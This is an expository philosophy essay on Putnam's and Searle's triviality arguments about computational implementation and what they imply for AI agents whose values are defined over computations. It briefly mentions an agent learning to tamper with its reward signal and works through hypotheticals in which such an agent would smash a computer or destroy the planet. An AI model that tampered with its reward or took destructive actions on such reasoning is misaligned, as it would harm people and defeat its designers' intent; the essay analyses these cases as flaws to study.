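# Does every physical system run every computation? The triviality arguments and agents that value computations

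## Computations, physical systems and values that refer to them

A computation is a procedure that turns some symbols into others by fixed rules, as long division does. Mathematicians study computations in the abstract, while engineers, psychologists and philosophers mostly care about the physical systems that carry them out, such as calculators, laptops and perhaps brains. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system carries out. Hardly anyone doubts that a laptop implements programs, but it is hard to say what the laptop has that a rock lacks. In *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of a recent book, Kersten (2026) asks what distinguishes phones, laptops and brains from rocks, buckets of water and solar systems.

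Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a natural understanding of implementation, (nearly) every physical system implements (nearly) every computation. Arguments for this conclusion are called *triviality arguments*, because they make it trivial to say of any particular system that it computes something. Putnam and Searle were criticizing theories of the mind, but the same arguments bear on a newer idea in the study of rational choice, an agent whose preferences concern which computations the universe runs. If every system runs every computation, such an agent has no basis for choosing between its options, because the same computations run whatever it does.

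### Automata and mappings

A *finite-state automaton* is one of the simplest machines in the theory of computation. It has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state. For example, an automaton might have two states, A and B, and the rule that A goes to B and B goes to A. If it starts in A, it passes through A, B, A, B and so on for as long as it runs. The sequence of states on a particular run is a *trace*. This automaton has no inputs, so its starting state determines every later state. Other automata have inputs and outputs, and their rule gives a next state for each combination of state and input. For example, whether a push-button lamp will be on a moment from now depends on whether it is already on and whether someone presses the button.

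The states A and B are formal objects, so they have no mass or location. Relating them to a physical system requires a *mapping*, a rule that assigns physical states to the formal states of a computation. For a blinking warning light, the mapping could assign every physical state in which the bulb is lit to A and every one in which it is dark to B. The bulb has uncountably many exact physical states and the automaton has only two, so the mapping must assign many physical states to the same formal state.

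With these pieces one can write down the simple mapping account of implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces it to Putnam's early papers and gives it two clauses. A physical system implements a computation if there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's formal states, and if the physical transitions mirror the formal ones. Mirroring means this: suppose the formal rule takes s₁ to s₂. Then whenever the system enters a physical state that the mapping assigns to s₁, it goes on to a physical state that the mapping assigns to s₂. Write f for the mapping, N(p) for the physical state that follows p, and δ for the automaton's rule, and the condition is

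f(N(p)) = δ(f(p)).

Letting the physics run and then applying the mapping gives the same formal state as applying the mapping and then the automaton's rule. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, starts from nearly the same definition but also requires each physical state to cause the next. Scientists still work with mappings. In the Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?*, the researcher Korbel explains that he and his collaborator Wolpert can say what a system computes because they have an explicit mapping between an abstract device and a real dynamic system.

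The simple mapping account is very permissive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a rock in the morning sun warms from T degrees to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. A NOT gate is a circuit element that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If its output feeds back in as its input, it goes 0, 1, 0, 1, which is the two-state automaton under other names. If we assign T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock's warming mirrors the gate's run, so on the simple mapping account the rock implements the gate's computation. Nothing in the account's two clauses forbids grouping T with T+2, just as we group all the states of a lit bulb. Most people feel that this is a cheat, but it takes some work to say which further clause would forbid it without also ruling out the laptop.

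The complaint should not depend on confusing computing with being modelled by a computer. The fact that a meteorologist's computer can simulate a hurricane does not imply that the hurricane computes anything. The claim is that the rock itself does what the gate does.

### How much does everything compute?

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes, and its versions differ greatly. *Unlimited pancomputationalism* is the view that every physical system implements every computation. Some defenders make the slightly weaker claim that every sufficiently complex system implements a very large number of different computations. Putnam offered a proof of the unlimited view for automata without inputs and outputs. *Limited pancomputationalism* is the much weaker claim that every system implements at least one computation, or a few, and that objective features of the system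 determine which.

Chalmers, one of the best-known opponents of the unlimited view, accepts the limited one. On the limited view, a rock and a chess computer both compute, but they compute different things, which explains why only the computer plays chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes two objections to this view. First, computer science would have to cover every physical process, which computer scientists do not seem to want. Second, one system fits indefinitely many computational descriptions. For example, one can model a galaxy as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell updates according to its neighbours, using large or small cells and long or short time steps. The galaxy would then seem to run all these automata at once.

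Running that many computations is probably not a problem for an agent with preferences about computations, because the galaxy's physics still determines which ones it runs, and a different galaxy or a brain would run a different set. Unlimited pancomputationalism removes these differences because it holds that every physical system runs every computation.

Some physicists hold a third view, ontic pancomputationalism, on which the universe itself is a computer. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin took it to be a giant cellular automaton, while others think it is a quantum computer. This is a thesis about what the world fundamentally consists of, and it does little to settle which computations the rock runs. Even if the rock is a region of a cosmic cellular automaton, that leaves open whether the region is also running a chess program.

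### Minds and values

Putnam wanted to refute the computational theory of cognition, which holds that thinking is a kind of computation and that the computations in a person's brain explain what the person does. Chalmers identifies a bolder thesis at stake, which he calls computational sufficiency. It says that there is a class of automata such that anything that implements one of them has a mind. If unlimited pancomputationalism is also true, the rock implements those automata along with all the others, so it has a mind. One can accept that or give up computational sufficiency. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

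Computationalism about value is a different doctrine. It is the view that nothing matters to an agent except which computations run and what they output. Neither doctrine implies the other. A person could believe that minds are computations and still want to visit the real Grand Canyon rather than a perfect simulation. Conversely, an agent could care a great deal about computations that contain no minds, such as simulations of crystals.

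Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, in the book that Kersten reviews, argue that consciousness likely requires physical qualities that go beyond any computational description. If they are right, an agent that wants people to be happy and defines happiness as a certain computation is wrong about happiness. This would not be a problem for an agent that just wants certain programs to run, because its preference does not depend on a theory of consciousness. A triviality argument threatens both agents, because each needs there to be a fact about which computations run and which do not.

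### Why anyone would score outcomes by their computations

People want things like dinner, diamonds and the company of their friends. The reason to design an agent that wants programs to run instead comes from the problem of how to write preferences down at all.

In decision theory, a loss function often represents an agent's preferences by giving each outcome a number, with lower numbers for better outcomes. The agent then picks the course of action with the lowest expected loss. (A utility function is a loss function with the sign reversed.) The natural candidates for these outcomes are states of the world as the agent's theory of physics describes them, but theories of physics change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature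 depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is about atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model at all, leaving its goal with nothing to refer to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and entities in the agent's model.

One could try to translate the agent's utility function from its old model to its new one. If U gives a utility to each state of the old model, and φ turns each state x of the new model into a state of the old one, then U(φ(x)) gives a utility to each new state. De Blanc's method for finding φ automatically searches for a pair of probabilistic translations, one in each direction, under which each model reproduces the other's transitions and sensory predictions as closely as possible. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor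 with four positions and then learns that the corridor has five. The best translation matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old interior positions, so the agent sensibly went on wanting the right-hand end. But De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies, and the change from classical to quantum mechanics is much greater than the addition of one position.

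Another option is to score the agent's own sense data, whose format stays the same whatever physics turns out to be. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this with a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the agent's builders want, and the agent may learn to tamper with the signal. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raises a related objection in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 podcast interview with Filan. She says she cares about a person's suffering even if she does not see the person, which a loss over observations cannot capture.

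Computations seem to offer both advantages. A program's output on a given input does not depend on whether the world consists of atoms, fields or strings, so the domain stays fixed through any revolution in physics. Computations can also run where the agent is not looking. These advantages motivate a *loss over computations*, a rule that scores outcomes by which computations run in them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 restatement of the theory, adds that all agents of this kind have preferences over the same domain, which makes it easy to define what it means for two of them to want the same thing. This is awkward to define for agents that score their own observations and actions, since a person and a robot have different senses and bodies.

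Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who together proposed such agents in 2021, use two examples to show how ordinary-sounding preferences fit this form. One is a selfish agent. The relevant computation is the agent's own source code, a program that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far as input and outputs its next action. If the universe runs that program on a certain history, then the agent exists and has lived through that history. The agent's losses therefore depend on which histories the universe runs its code on. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, the agent wants the universe to run its code on an input that amounts to taking a nice bath and eating some really tasty food.

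The other example is a diamond maximizer, an agent that wants as much diamond as possible to exist. Its designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond. They might choose classical physics and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or nonrelativistic quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. Kosoy and Appel regard this choice as a matter of definition. The two definitions may agree in our universe but disagree in another. The relevant computations are then simulations of the chosen physics, programs that compute how one of its states develops into the next. The agent's loss is low when the universe runs such a simulation with a lot of diamond in it. If the agent later discovers that the world really consists of something else, it can keep the same loss function and only has to work out whether that something else runs a simulation containing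 diamond.

To an agent that values computations, a faithful simulation of a diamond in a data centre is as good as a diamond. Kosoy accepts this and says that, to a computationalist, there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan asked her about two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical universe, and one that runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum universe. She agreed that her agents' losses can hardly distinguish between them. She grants that one may find this objectionable, or may find it liberating because it removes worries about whether we ourselves live in a simulation.

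### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel call their theory infra-Bayesian physicalism. "Physicalism" refers to the agent's point of view, which doesn't divide the world into the agent and its environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes the physical universe and the outputs of programs together, and relates the two. For instance, the number on a calculator's screen is also the output of a multiplication program. The agent may be unsure about both, since it can't observe the whole universe or run every program. An operation called the bridge transform turns such a hypothesis into beliefs about which computations the universe is running. The agent looks for itself in that universe by asking which inputs its own source code runs on, and it judges its possible policies by a loss over computations.

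The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every event a single probability. *Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty that an agent expresses with an unweighted set of probability assignments. Kosoy's simplest example, from an earlier interview with Filan (2021), is an event whose probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Suppose an agent will lose 10 dollars if the event happens, but can pay 4 dollars now to avoid the risk. If the agent averaged over the interval, it would use a probability of 0.375, expect to lose 3.75 dollars, and decline to pay. An infra-Bayesian agent instead prepares for the worst case in the set, a probability of 0.45, where the expected loss is 4.50 dollars, so it pays.

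This caution lets the agent hold a belief about one part of the world without assigning probabilities to the rest. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. The agent represents this hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are zero, with no restriction on the odd bits. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and Kosoy points out that if these are bad enough, the Bayesian can fail to learn even the pattern in the even bits. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent can likewise allow that a program's output might be 0 or 1 without assigning a probability to either.

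The diamond maximizer, then, never has to translate quantum fields back into carbon atoms. But it needs a criterion for whether the quantum fields are running the carbon-atom program, because inspection isn't enough to tell. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* considers what it would take for the universe not to compute 7 × 9. Nobody could ever enter the calculation into a working calculator or do it in their head, which is reasonable enough, but there could also never be 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. If a tray of objects counts as computing 7 × 9, then by similar reasoning the rock in the morning sun could count as running computations too.

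## The argument that a rock runs every program

Putnam argued that a rock lying in the shade, doing nothing noticeable, runs every finite-state automaton. This is much stronger than the claim that a rock imitates a NOT gate while it warms up.

The argument starts from multiple realizability, an idea that supporters of the computational theory of mind like. The same program can run on transistors, brass gears or water flowing through pipes, because the pattern of its steps makes it that program. This is a major reason to think that a machine could have a mind like ours. But if only the pattern matters, then anything with the pattern runs the program, including things that supporters of the theory never meant to include. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, credits an early version of this worry to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun could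 have the functional organization of a human being, if one groups its states suitably. Putnam had remarked in 1967 that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, and by 1988 he had a proof of a stronger claim.

Shagrir splits the argument into two premises. The first is the mathematical claim that for every physical system and every automaton, there is a mapping under which the system's transitions mirror the automaton's. The second is the simple mapping account, which holds that such a mapping is all that implementation takes. Together they imply that every physical system implements every automaton. Putnam proved the mathematical premise. The simple mapping account still has defenders, including Schweizer, who favors it in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* because it adds nothing to the mathematical theory of computation. Turing's machines follow their rules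 regardless of what the symbols mean, and Schweizer suspects that philosophers who want to add a condition about meaning are mostly protecting a theory of the mind.

### Putnam's proof

The theorem appears in an appendix to Putnam's book *Representation and Reality*. It states that every ordinary open system "realizes" (Putnam's word for "implements") every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A rock is open because light, heat and gravity reach it. The theorem covers automata without inputs or outputs.

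Putnam starts from the principle that an ordinary system is never in the same *maximal state* at two different times, where a maximal state is the system's total state, down to the last particle. He calls this the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. He argues that it holds because electromagnetic or gravitational radiation from some natural clock always reaches the system and changes it slightly. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument, but notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system return to an earlier state. Even then, the theorem would hold for every system that doesn't repeat itself, so the triviality problem would remain.

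*Three challenges to Chalmers on computational implementation* (Sprevak 2012) describes the principle using a space with one point for every total state the rock could be in. As the rock's atoms jiggle, the rock traces a path through this space. According to the principle, the path never returns to a point it has already passed through.

Putnam cuts seven minutes of this line, from 12:00 to 12:07, into seven pieces. Piece s₁ contains every total state the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Piece s₂ covers the next minute, and so on up to s₇. No total state belongs to two pieces, because the line never passes through the same state twice.

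Now take the automaton that goes back and forth between A and B. Over seven minutes, at one state per minute, it should go ABABABA. So Putnam defines two physical states by grouping the pieces with "or":

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock is in state a whenever its total state lies in any of the four pieces listed for a. The mapping sends a to A and b to B. During the seven minutes the rock goes through the sequence abababa, which the mapping turns into ABABABA, as required.

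The warming rock example used the same method with temperatures. It could have failed if a cloud had passed and the rock had cooled from T+3 back to T+2, because temperatures can repeat. If Putnam is right that total states never repeat, his argument works without the sun or any other visible change.

The argument also works for an automaton that does more than alternate between two states. For example, a less regular automaton might have four states, C, D, E and F, and a rule that C goes to D, D to E, E to F, and F back to D. If it starts in C and takes six steps, it goes through C, D, E, F, D, E, F. This sequence has seven entries, so it can be matched to the same seven minutes of the same rock.

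| Time | Piece of the rock's path | Two-state automaton | Four-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | A | C |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | B | D |
| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | A | E |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | B | F |
| 12:04–12:05 | s₅ | A | D |
| 12:05–12:06 | s₆ | B | E |
| 12:06–12:07 | s₇ | A | F |

The mapping groups the pieces that share a letter in the last column. C is s₁, D is "s₂ or s₅", E is "s₃ or s₆", and F is "s₄ or s₇". Every transition matches the rule. For example, the rule takes D to E, and the rock goes from s₂ to s₃ and from s₅ to s₆. The rock ran both automata at once without being altered.

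The table also shows why Putnam needs his principle. Suppose the rock returned during the fifth minute to a total state it had been in during the second. The mapping for the four-state automaton would still work, because both minutes belong to D. But the two-state automaton needs B in the second minute and A in the fifth, so its mapping would have to send one physical state to both B and A, which no mapping can do. If total states never repeat, this conflict never arises.

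The same method therefore works for any finite-state automaton. We work out the automaton's run, cut the rock's seven-minute history into as many pieces as the run has states, and group the pieces that share a formal state. A laptop has finite memory, so it is in principle a finite-state automaton too, although it has more states than anyone could list. If it spends seven minutes playing chess against itself, there is a mapping under which the rock plays the same game. Whoever writes down that mapping must already know the moves, which is one reason some critics want to limit how complicated a mapping may be.

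So far the proof only matches the rock's history to the program's. Putnam also wanted to show that the rock's being in a *causes* it to go into b. Suppose the rock is in a at some moment in the third minute. Knowing only that it is in a leaves open which of four separate minutes it is in. Putnam's second principle, the Principle of Continuity, says that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous. He argues that a mathematically omniscient being could use this principle, together with the conditions at the rock's boundary at that moment (what is reaching it from outside), to work out exactly which total state the rock is in. Given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, the being could then calculate everything the rock does next, including its passage into b at 12:03. In that sense a determines b. Chalmers objects that the being is unfairly allowed to know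 in advance what the surroundings will do to the rock during the next minute.

### Grouped states and clock times

Many people first object that a is not a real physical state. The rock's states at 12:00 and 12:06 seem to have nothing special in common except that Putnam put them on the same list.

Sprevak replies that it is legitimate to group unconnected regions of the space of total states, because physicists routinely do it. Many different arrangements of moving atoms have the same thermal energy, and physicists treat having that much thermal energy as a legitimate state. The same is true of electric charge and of the states of many ordinary computers, which can involve signals in different components in different places.

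As Sprevak acknowledges, the better version of the objection is that some groupings are legitimate and others are not. This is surely right as far as it goes. A physicist can explain thermal energy to someone who has never seen the rock, but can explain the grouping a only by listing its members. That is a difference in how we explain them, though, and the objector still needs a rule for deciding which groupings are legitimate. Chalmers doubts that there is any objective line between natural and unnatural states that could serve as this rule. The rule would have to be objective, because whether something has a mind shouldn't depend on how anyone prefers to classify its states.

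Chalmers says that another common complaint misreads the argument. The complaint is that Putnam's states vary with time, as if he had simply decreed that the rock counts as A in odd minutes and as B in even ones. Putnam does use the clock to pick out the total states that belong to the set s₃, but they belong to it whatever the time is. Similarly, pupils grouped by their order of arrival on the first morning of school could still be in those groups in June. If the rock returned to one of the total states in s₃ next Tuesday, it would be in state a then too.

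So Chalmers relies instead on a third objection, that the rock fails to satisfy *strong conditionals*, which are claims about what it would do whenever it was in a given state. Bishop's *Dancing with pixies*, written against the background of this sort of criticism, argues for a weaker result than Putnam's.

### Inputs, outputs and behaviourism

Putnam saw that his theorem could not extend to every automaton with inputs and outputs, because a system has to be able to take inputs and give outputs before it can implement one, and a rock has no keyboard, for example. We are also stricter about what counts as an input or output than about what counts as an internal state. Our purposes usually restrict what can count as a key press or a printed answer, so the mapping can't assign these arbitrarily.

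He therefore argued for the narrower result that any physical system with the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton. Chalmers gives an example of why this is still alarming. Suppose a box outputs 0 whatever number it is given. A second machine calculates exhaustively whether a number is prime, but outputs only zeros, both during the calculation and at the end, whatever the answer. Given the number 91, the box passes through a series of total states, as everything does. We can assign the first to the state in which the prime tester begins its work on 91, the next to the state that follows, and so on to the end of the calculation. Both devices output only zeros, so their outputs match at every step. By Putnam's standard, the box has therefore tested 91 for primality, even though it seems not to be testing for primes.

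Putnam used this result to argue that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" Functionalism holds that to have a mental state is to have a certain functional organization, while behaviourism holds that it is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists generally think they have improved on behaviourism, and their improvement depends on being able to say that two systems behave alike but have different organizations inside. They can't say this if every system with the right behaviour has the organization.

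A functionalist might try to avoid this conclusion by requiring the right inputs and outputs, and Sprevak considers a lax and a strict reading of that requirement. On the lax reading, the physical inputs and outputs only have to mirror the formal ones under some mapping. But a thin layer around the rock is also an open system, with its own path that never repeats a state, so one can group its states into whatever inputs and outputs one wants, and the rock still implements nearly every computation. On the strict reading, inputs and outputs must be of the right physical type. A word processor has to take keystrokes and produce written text, which no brick wall does. This excludes the wall but doesn't constrain what happens between the keystroke and the text. Sprevak points out that cognitive scientists often agree about what people do but disagree about the inner process that produces it, and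 they would have nothing to disagree about if Putnam is right.

Chalmers describes another route to the same conclusion, which Putnam doesn't mention and which involves no peculiar groupings. A standard theorem says that any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behaviour. For the box and the prime tester, the simpler automaton has one state and always outputs 0. Chalmers combines the theorem with a plausible principle that if a simple automaton is enough to produce a system's behaviour, and a more elaborate automaton in the same system merely implements the simple one, then the system's mental properties come from the simple one and the rest is engineering detail. It follows that any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. Functionalists have to give up either the principle or the idea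 that finite-state automata are the right description of a mind, and Chalmers gives up the second.

The input-output result is less dramatic than the rock argument, but it should be at least as worrying to anyone who cares which of two programs a system is running and not just what its output is.

### Searle's wall

Searle's argument is often mentioned alongside Putnam's, but it is different. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, asked what sort of fact about a brain could make it a computer. Turing's machines write 0s and 1s on a tape, but a home computer has no tape, only voltages that we treat as 0s and 1s. Cognitive scientists had also said that the hardware could be almost anything. Searle cites one who imagined logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and another who imagined pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine.

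Searle thought they should have been worried. Nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. On the textbook definition, a computer only has to contain things we can count as 0s and 1s, and we can count anything as a 0 or a 1. Searle concluded that, by this definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall runs every program, including any that the brain runs.

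Searle doesn't prove this. As Sprevak reconstructs his reasoning, a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all moving, so it would be surprising if no pattern in their activity matched the one in the computer. This argument doesn't identify the matching pattern, and it may not extend to objects much smaller than walls. Putnam's construction addresses both problems, since it specifies the mapping and works for objects of any size. Shagrir reports that Jack Copeland proved a version of Searle's claim in 1996. Copeland showed that there is a suitable way to label the parts of any object with enough distinguishable parts, provided that the computer's registers (its small storage slots) may occupy different parts of the object at different times. Copeland was unhappy with the result and blamed the notion of implementation behind it.

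Searle's main point, however, was that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass: "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." He thought that one could probably exclude the wall by tightening the definition of computation, for instance by requiring causal relations among the program's states, and he agreed that programmers and engineers would be right to want this. But in his view a tighter definition wouldn't solve the deeper problem.

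Searle illustrates this with a chair. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature that we could sit on, but they would function as chairs only once someone used them or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, he grants that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched the structure of vi, a text editor, but he thinks that calling the pattern a computation requires someone to interpret it. The user of an ordinary computer does this interpreting, but it isn't clear who the user of a brain would be. Searle thinks the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, not that it is false.

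### Too much computation, or none

Putnam's argument leaves the facts about implementation objective. As Sprevak notes, the simple mapping account makes no reference to anybody's beliefs or interests. A mapping either exists or it doesn't, and Putnam objects that one always exists, so the account implies that the rock was playing chess long before there were people. Searle holds that nothing computes apart from an observer. On his view, the rock wasn't playing chess then, and a laptop that happened to assemble itself on an empty planet wouldn't be playing chess either.

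A definition of implementation that admitted laptops and excluded rocks would refute Putnam's conclusion, but Searle could accept the definition. He could say that it picks out objects with a certain physical structure, much as one could pick out objects shaped like chairs, and that whether such an object computes still depends on how people use or interpret it.

Searle's position also needs a much weaker premise than Putnam's. Schweizer argues that two rival interpretations of a system are enough to show that computation is not intrinsic to it, even if the system doesn't run everything. For example, a circuit's output voltage might be high if at least one of its two inputs is high. If high means 1, the circuit computes OR. If high means 0, the output is 0 whenever at least one input is 0, so it computes AND. Nothing in the circuit favours either reading, so Schweizer concludes that there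 is no objective fact about which function it "actually" computes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the same ambiguity to argue that computational structure cannot be what makes a system conscious.

This inference seems too quick. One system can run several computations at once, just as a man can be both a brother and an uncle. The galaxy fits many cellular automata, and the circuit computes OR under one mapping and AND under another, both of which are facts about the circuit. A problem arises only if every system computes everything, and showing that requires Putnam's argument.

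### The mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) is the fullest recent restatement of Searle's point. Alexander Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he presents the paper's findings as his own, not his employer's, and that readers downloaded it 28,304 times within six weeks.

Lerchner improves on Searle by locating more exactly where the observer comes in. He accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage through physics alone, but argues that physics doesn't supply the decision to treat a whole range of voltages as one symbol from a fixed, finite alphabet. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit but not in the computation, because both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner calls the assignment of voltages to symbols "alphabetization" and whoever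 makes it the "mapmaker". In his view, the mapmaker must have experiences, because only a creature with experiences has the concepts that symbols stand for. He infers that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it, which goes further than Searle did in 1990.

His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of stable voltages. The series can be interpreted as a melody, as the same melody backwards, or as a stream of stock market prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one interpretation over the others.

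The example is less damaging than it looks, because the melody and the prices may well be one computation with two meanings, and on Schweizer's account meanings are not part of a computation. The backwards melody is a better case, but it needs a special device. Suppose a device plays the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth, three Gs and an E flat, as the voltages 1, 1, 1, 2. Played backwards, the notes are an E flat and three Gs, so the new key would have to read the first 1 as E flat and the next 1 as G. No fixed key can do this. A key could work if it applied to the device's total states, which never repeat, but then Lerchner would be using Putnam's construction, and any reply to Putnam would also be a reply to him.

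In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) answer both Lerchner and Searle. They concede that labels such as "1" depend on an observer, and that engineers choose the threshold above which a voltage counts as high. But once the threshold is fixed, the device, not the label, determines whether a voltage in that range opens a gate or drives the next transistor. If 2.0 and 2.1 volts have the same effect on the rest of the circuit, they are equivalent within the circuit, however an observer labels them.

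This seems to be the right answer to the worry about labels, and Searle's concession about vi makes it easier to accept. If the pattern could be there in the brain for us to discover, someone who cares about the pattern can accept Searle's use of the word "computation". But they still need the pattern to be rarer than Putnam says. Ma and Kanai admit that a single run, taken alone, fits many computations, so they too have to appeal to what the circuit would have done on other runs.

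## What the argument would do to a loss over computations

Suppose Putnam is right and every physical system runs every computation. An agent is standing next to a computer that is off. The computer holds a program S, which simulates a happy minute in the lives of some people and then repeats. The agent was designed to value S, so its designer presumably expects it to switch the computer on.

Whether it has any reason to do so depends on what its loss measures. The loss could depend only on whether S runs, on how often S runs, or on what programs output, regardless of whether anything runs them.

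### Does S run at all?

The simplest loss is 0 if S runs somewhere in the universe and 1 if it runs nowhere. If nobody else is running S and rocks don't count as running it, then switching the computer on gives a loss of 0 and leaving it off gives a loss of 1, so the agent switches it on. If Putnam is right, rocks and the switched-off computer are already running S, so the loss is 0 whether or not the agent switches the computer on.

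It doesn't help to value more programs, or to value them in a more complicated way. Let R(a) be the set of computations that the universe runs if the agent takes action a, and let the loss be any function L of this set. According to unlimited pancomputationalism, R(a) is the set of all computations, whatever a is. So for any two actions a and b,

L(R(a)) = L(R(b)).

The agent could blow up the computer, and most of the planet with it, without changing its loss, so long as some matter remained.

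Kosoy says that her agents count two exact copies of the same thing as one, because their losses depend on which computations are running. She allows an indirect exception when the two copies take part in a single more complex computation. For example, if two copies of a simulated person play chess against each other, an agent could value the program that contains the whole game. But if every system runs every computation, the rock is running that program too.

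Kosoy and Appel noticed a milder version of the problem. Some hypotheses predict a huge number of copies of the agent, with all sorts of experiences. These hypotheses typically have little influence on which policy the agent chooses, because everything happens whatever it does. Take the selfish agent that wants a bath and tasty food. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, its best-off copy determines its loss. If the agent's code is running on every history that its decisions allow, some copy is surely already having a bath and tasty food. They mention an exception, a loss that depends only on the agent's actions and not on what it observes, but they consider it contrived.

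They count this as a merit of their theory, and it is easy to see why. Suppose the agent by the computer is 99% sure that everything runs everywhere. In that case both actions have a loss of 0. In the remaining 1%, leaving the computer off has a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore 0 for switching it on and 0.01 for leaving it off, so the agent presses the switch. The 99% adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. (The agent is not quite back to normal, though. If electricity adds 0.05 to its loss, it will leave the computer off, whereas an agent that had never heard of Putnam would pay.)

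However, this only works if the actions differ under some remaining hypothesis. A hypothesis with too many copies is a peculiar claim about the universe, and the agent can also consider universes with fewer. But Putnam's construction works in any universe whose matter doesn't return to earlier states, including all the ordinary ones. Unlimited pancomputationalism follows from a definition of "runs" and weak physical assumptions. If the designers wrote the simple mapping account into the loss, the agent has no other meaning of "runs" to be uncertain about.

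### How often does S run?

Perhaps the agent should want S to run as often as possible. Its loss could then be minus the number of runs. If the computer is on for an hour and rocks don't count as running S, S runs 60 times and the loss is −60.

If rocks do count as running S, we need a rule for counting how many times they run it. Suppose each separate solid object counts as running S once a minute. The agent now has a third option worth considering. It could smash the computer into 500 pieces, which together would count as running S 500 times a minute.

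| Action | Runs in an hour, if only working computers count | Runs in an hour, if every solid object counts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the computer on | 60 | 60 |
| Leave it off | 0 | 60 |
| Smash it into 500 pieces | 0 | 30,000 |

An agent that accepts the last column will smash the computer, and so will an agent that gives it only some credence. With 99% confidence that only working computers count, the agent expects 60 runs from switching the computer on and 0.01 × 30,000 = 300 from smashing it. Uncertainty protected the agent whose loss depended only on whether S runs, because that loss could never go below 0. Here, smashing the computer produces so many more runs under the strange hypothesis that 1% credence in it is enough to determine the decision.

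We could count kilograms instead of objects. Breaking something with a hammer doesn't change its mass, so the agent would be nearly indifferent again, with perhaps a slight dislike of nuclear reactions, which turn some matter into radiation. Between two universes, it would choose the one with more matter that lasted longer, whatever happened in it. Counting litres would give a different ranking, in which a block of foam could rank above a much heavier sack of sand.

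The same problem arises with time. S takes a minute on the computer, but a mapping can assign its steps to shorter slices of the rock's history, so that the rock runs S in a second. An hour then contains 3,600 runs instead of 60, and nothing about the rock determines which slices to use.

These rules all give finite counts because they leave out most of the mappings. Putnam cut the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 into equal pieces, but he could have put the first cut at 12:00:59, or at any of the infinitely many moments nearby. Each set of cuts gives another mapping. If every mapping counts as a run, S runs infinitely often with the computer on and infinitely often with it off. Subtracting one infinity from the other doesn't give a number, so the comparison is undefined. Even a small credence in this view makes the comparison undefined, because 1% of an infinite loss is still infinite.

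Physicists who want to count computations also face this problem. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) proposes that what observers should expect to see depends on the number of implementations of each computation, or on "some generalization of that if there are infinitely many". The obvious generalization is a measure, which assigns sizes to infinite collections as length does to sets of points on a line. But there are many possible measures. Spreading the cuts evenly over clock time, for example, can give a collection of mappings a different size than spreading them evenly over the distance that the rock's state travels. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding how much each mapping matters.

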